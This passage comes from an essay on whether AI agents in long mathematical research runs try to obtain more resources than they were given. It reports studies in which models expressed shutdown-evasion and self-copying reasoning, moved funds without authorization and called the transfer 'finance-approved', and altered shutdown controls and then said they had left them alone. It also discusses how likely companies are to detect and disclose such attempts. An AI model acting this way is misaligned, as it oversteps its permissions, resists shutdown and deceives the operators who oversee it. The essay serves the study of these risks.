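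*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined how such behaviour changes during training. The researchers gave 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval test to 16 saved versions of Olmo 3, an open model in which another project had looked for growing reward-seeking and not found it. A judge model decided whether each answer expressed reasoning aimed at things such as evading shutdown or making copies of itself. The share of answers that did was 25.0 percent before preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1 percent early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8 percent by the end.

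This reinforcement learning rewarded answers that code can check, including answers to mathematical problems, so it is limited evidence against the idea that training on mathematics steadily makes a model more inclined to gather power. The model has only 7 billion parameters, and the test covers what it writes, not what it does when it has tools. Two judge models also agreed on 69 percent of answers on average, and on only 55 percent at the peak.

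The objection about prompts has some force here, since Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone. Such wording may well inflate all the rates, but it cannot easily explain the rise and fall, because every version of the model answered the same prompts. They also estimated that prompt framing accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in scores.

### Persuading people to grant more

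The experiments described so far provide little evidence about persuasion, because they mostly treat a request for more resources as good behaviour. In the cloud-credit task of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, asking for an extension is part of the official procedure. A model that exaggerated its need would pass as long as it asked through the right channel and did not use the other team's credits.

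Some of their models misreported what they had done. One Gemini model described its unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved", and another changed the shutdown controls and then said it had left them alone. The researchers caution that such mismatches do not prove deliberate deception. Whatever the cause, an operator who set the next budget from such a final report would be relying on false information.

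A model can also obtain more money because it is sincerely too optimistic about its task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs of five leading models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run step by step and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that were going to fail, they still rated success as more than 70 percent likely after spending 60 percent of the budget, and recognized the failure only in the last fifth.

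Suppose an operator budgets $10,000 for a search and will stop it as soon as the model reports doubt that it can succeed. On a hopeless problem, a model like these would not report doubt until it had spent about $8,000. If the operator also uses such forecasts to decide whether to extend the budget, a hopeless search may be extended several times. This could happen without the model aiming to prolong the search, and an auditor checking for lies would not find any.

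The error sometimes goes the other way. The agents that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean greatly overestimated how long the remaining work would take. An operator can compare a model's past forecasts with what happened and correct for the usual error. Even late warnings are useful. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the model labelled them impossible, they saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens used on failures, and the success rate fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

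### What carries over to mathematical runs

Working on an open problem resembles the conditions in which models misbehaved most, because the task is long and the approved way of finishing it isn't working for most of that time. More compute would often help, but it would only improve the odds of a proof, whereas the shortcut in the office tasks finished the job at once. A model may also be less likely to try to exceed its limits if it can only edit a program, as with AlphaEvolve. The results apply best to agents that have a command line, a network connection and other agents to direct.

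Whether a rate of violations is low enough depends on the number of agents. Suppose one agent in a thousand would take resources it had not been given. Among the 60 or so subagents that worked on the zeta bound, the chance of at least one such case would be about 6 percent. Among the 10,000 agents in the group that solved Navier–Stokes, the expected number of cases would be ten. Copies of one model facing the same obstacle are likely to behave alike, so there might be no cases or a great many at once.

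None of the companies' accounts of the 2026 proofs describes a model trying to raise its own budget. How strongly this suggests that none tried depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attempt and published it. ROME's developers, for example, might have noticed only a larger bill if the firewall had not alerted them.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that models in these projects sometimes tried to get more than they were given. Suppose also that if they did, the company had a 50 percent chance of noticing and then a 30 percent chance of reporting it. Attempts would then have a 15 percent chance of being reported, so one account that mentions none lowers the probability that they happened from 50 to 46 percent. Six such accounts would lower it to 27 percent if they were independent, but the six projects come from two companies, each with its own disclosure habits. Counting them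 as two accounts lowers it to 42 percent.

Academic groups are somewhat more informative because they publish their systems' cheating in detail. The exploits that Farahbakhsh and colleagues list all involve scores and hidden data, not the spending limit. However, they found these while repairing evaluators, so they might have missed a program that quietly used extra machine time. If a single project's operator had a 90 percent chance of detecting and reporting an attempt, the absence of a report would lower the probability of an attempt from 50 to 9 percent, a larger reduction than all six company accounts achieve together.
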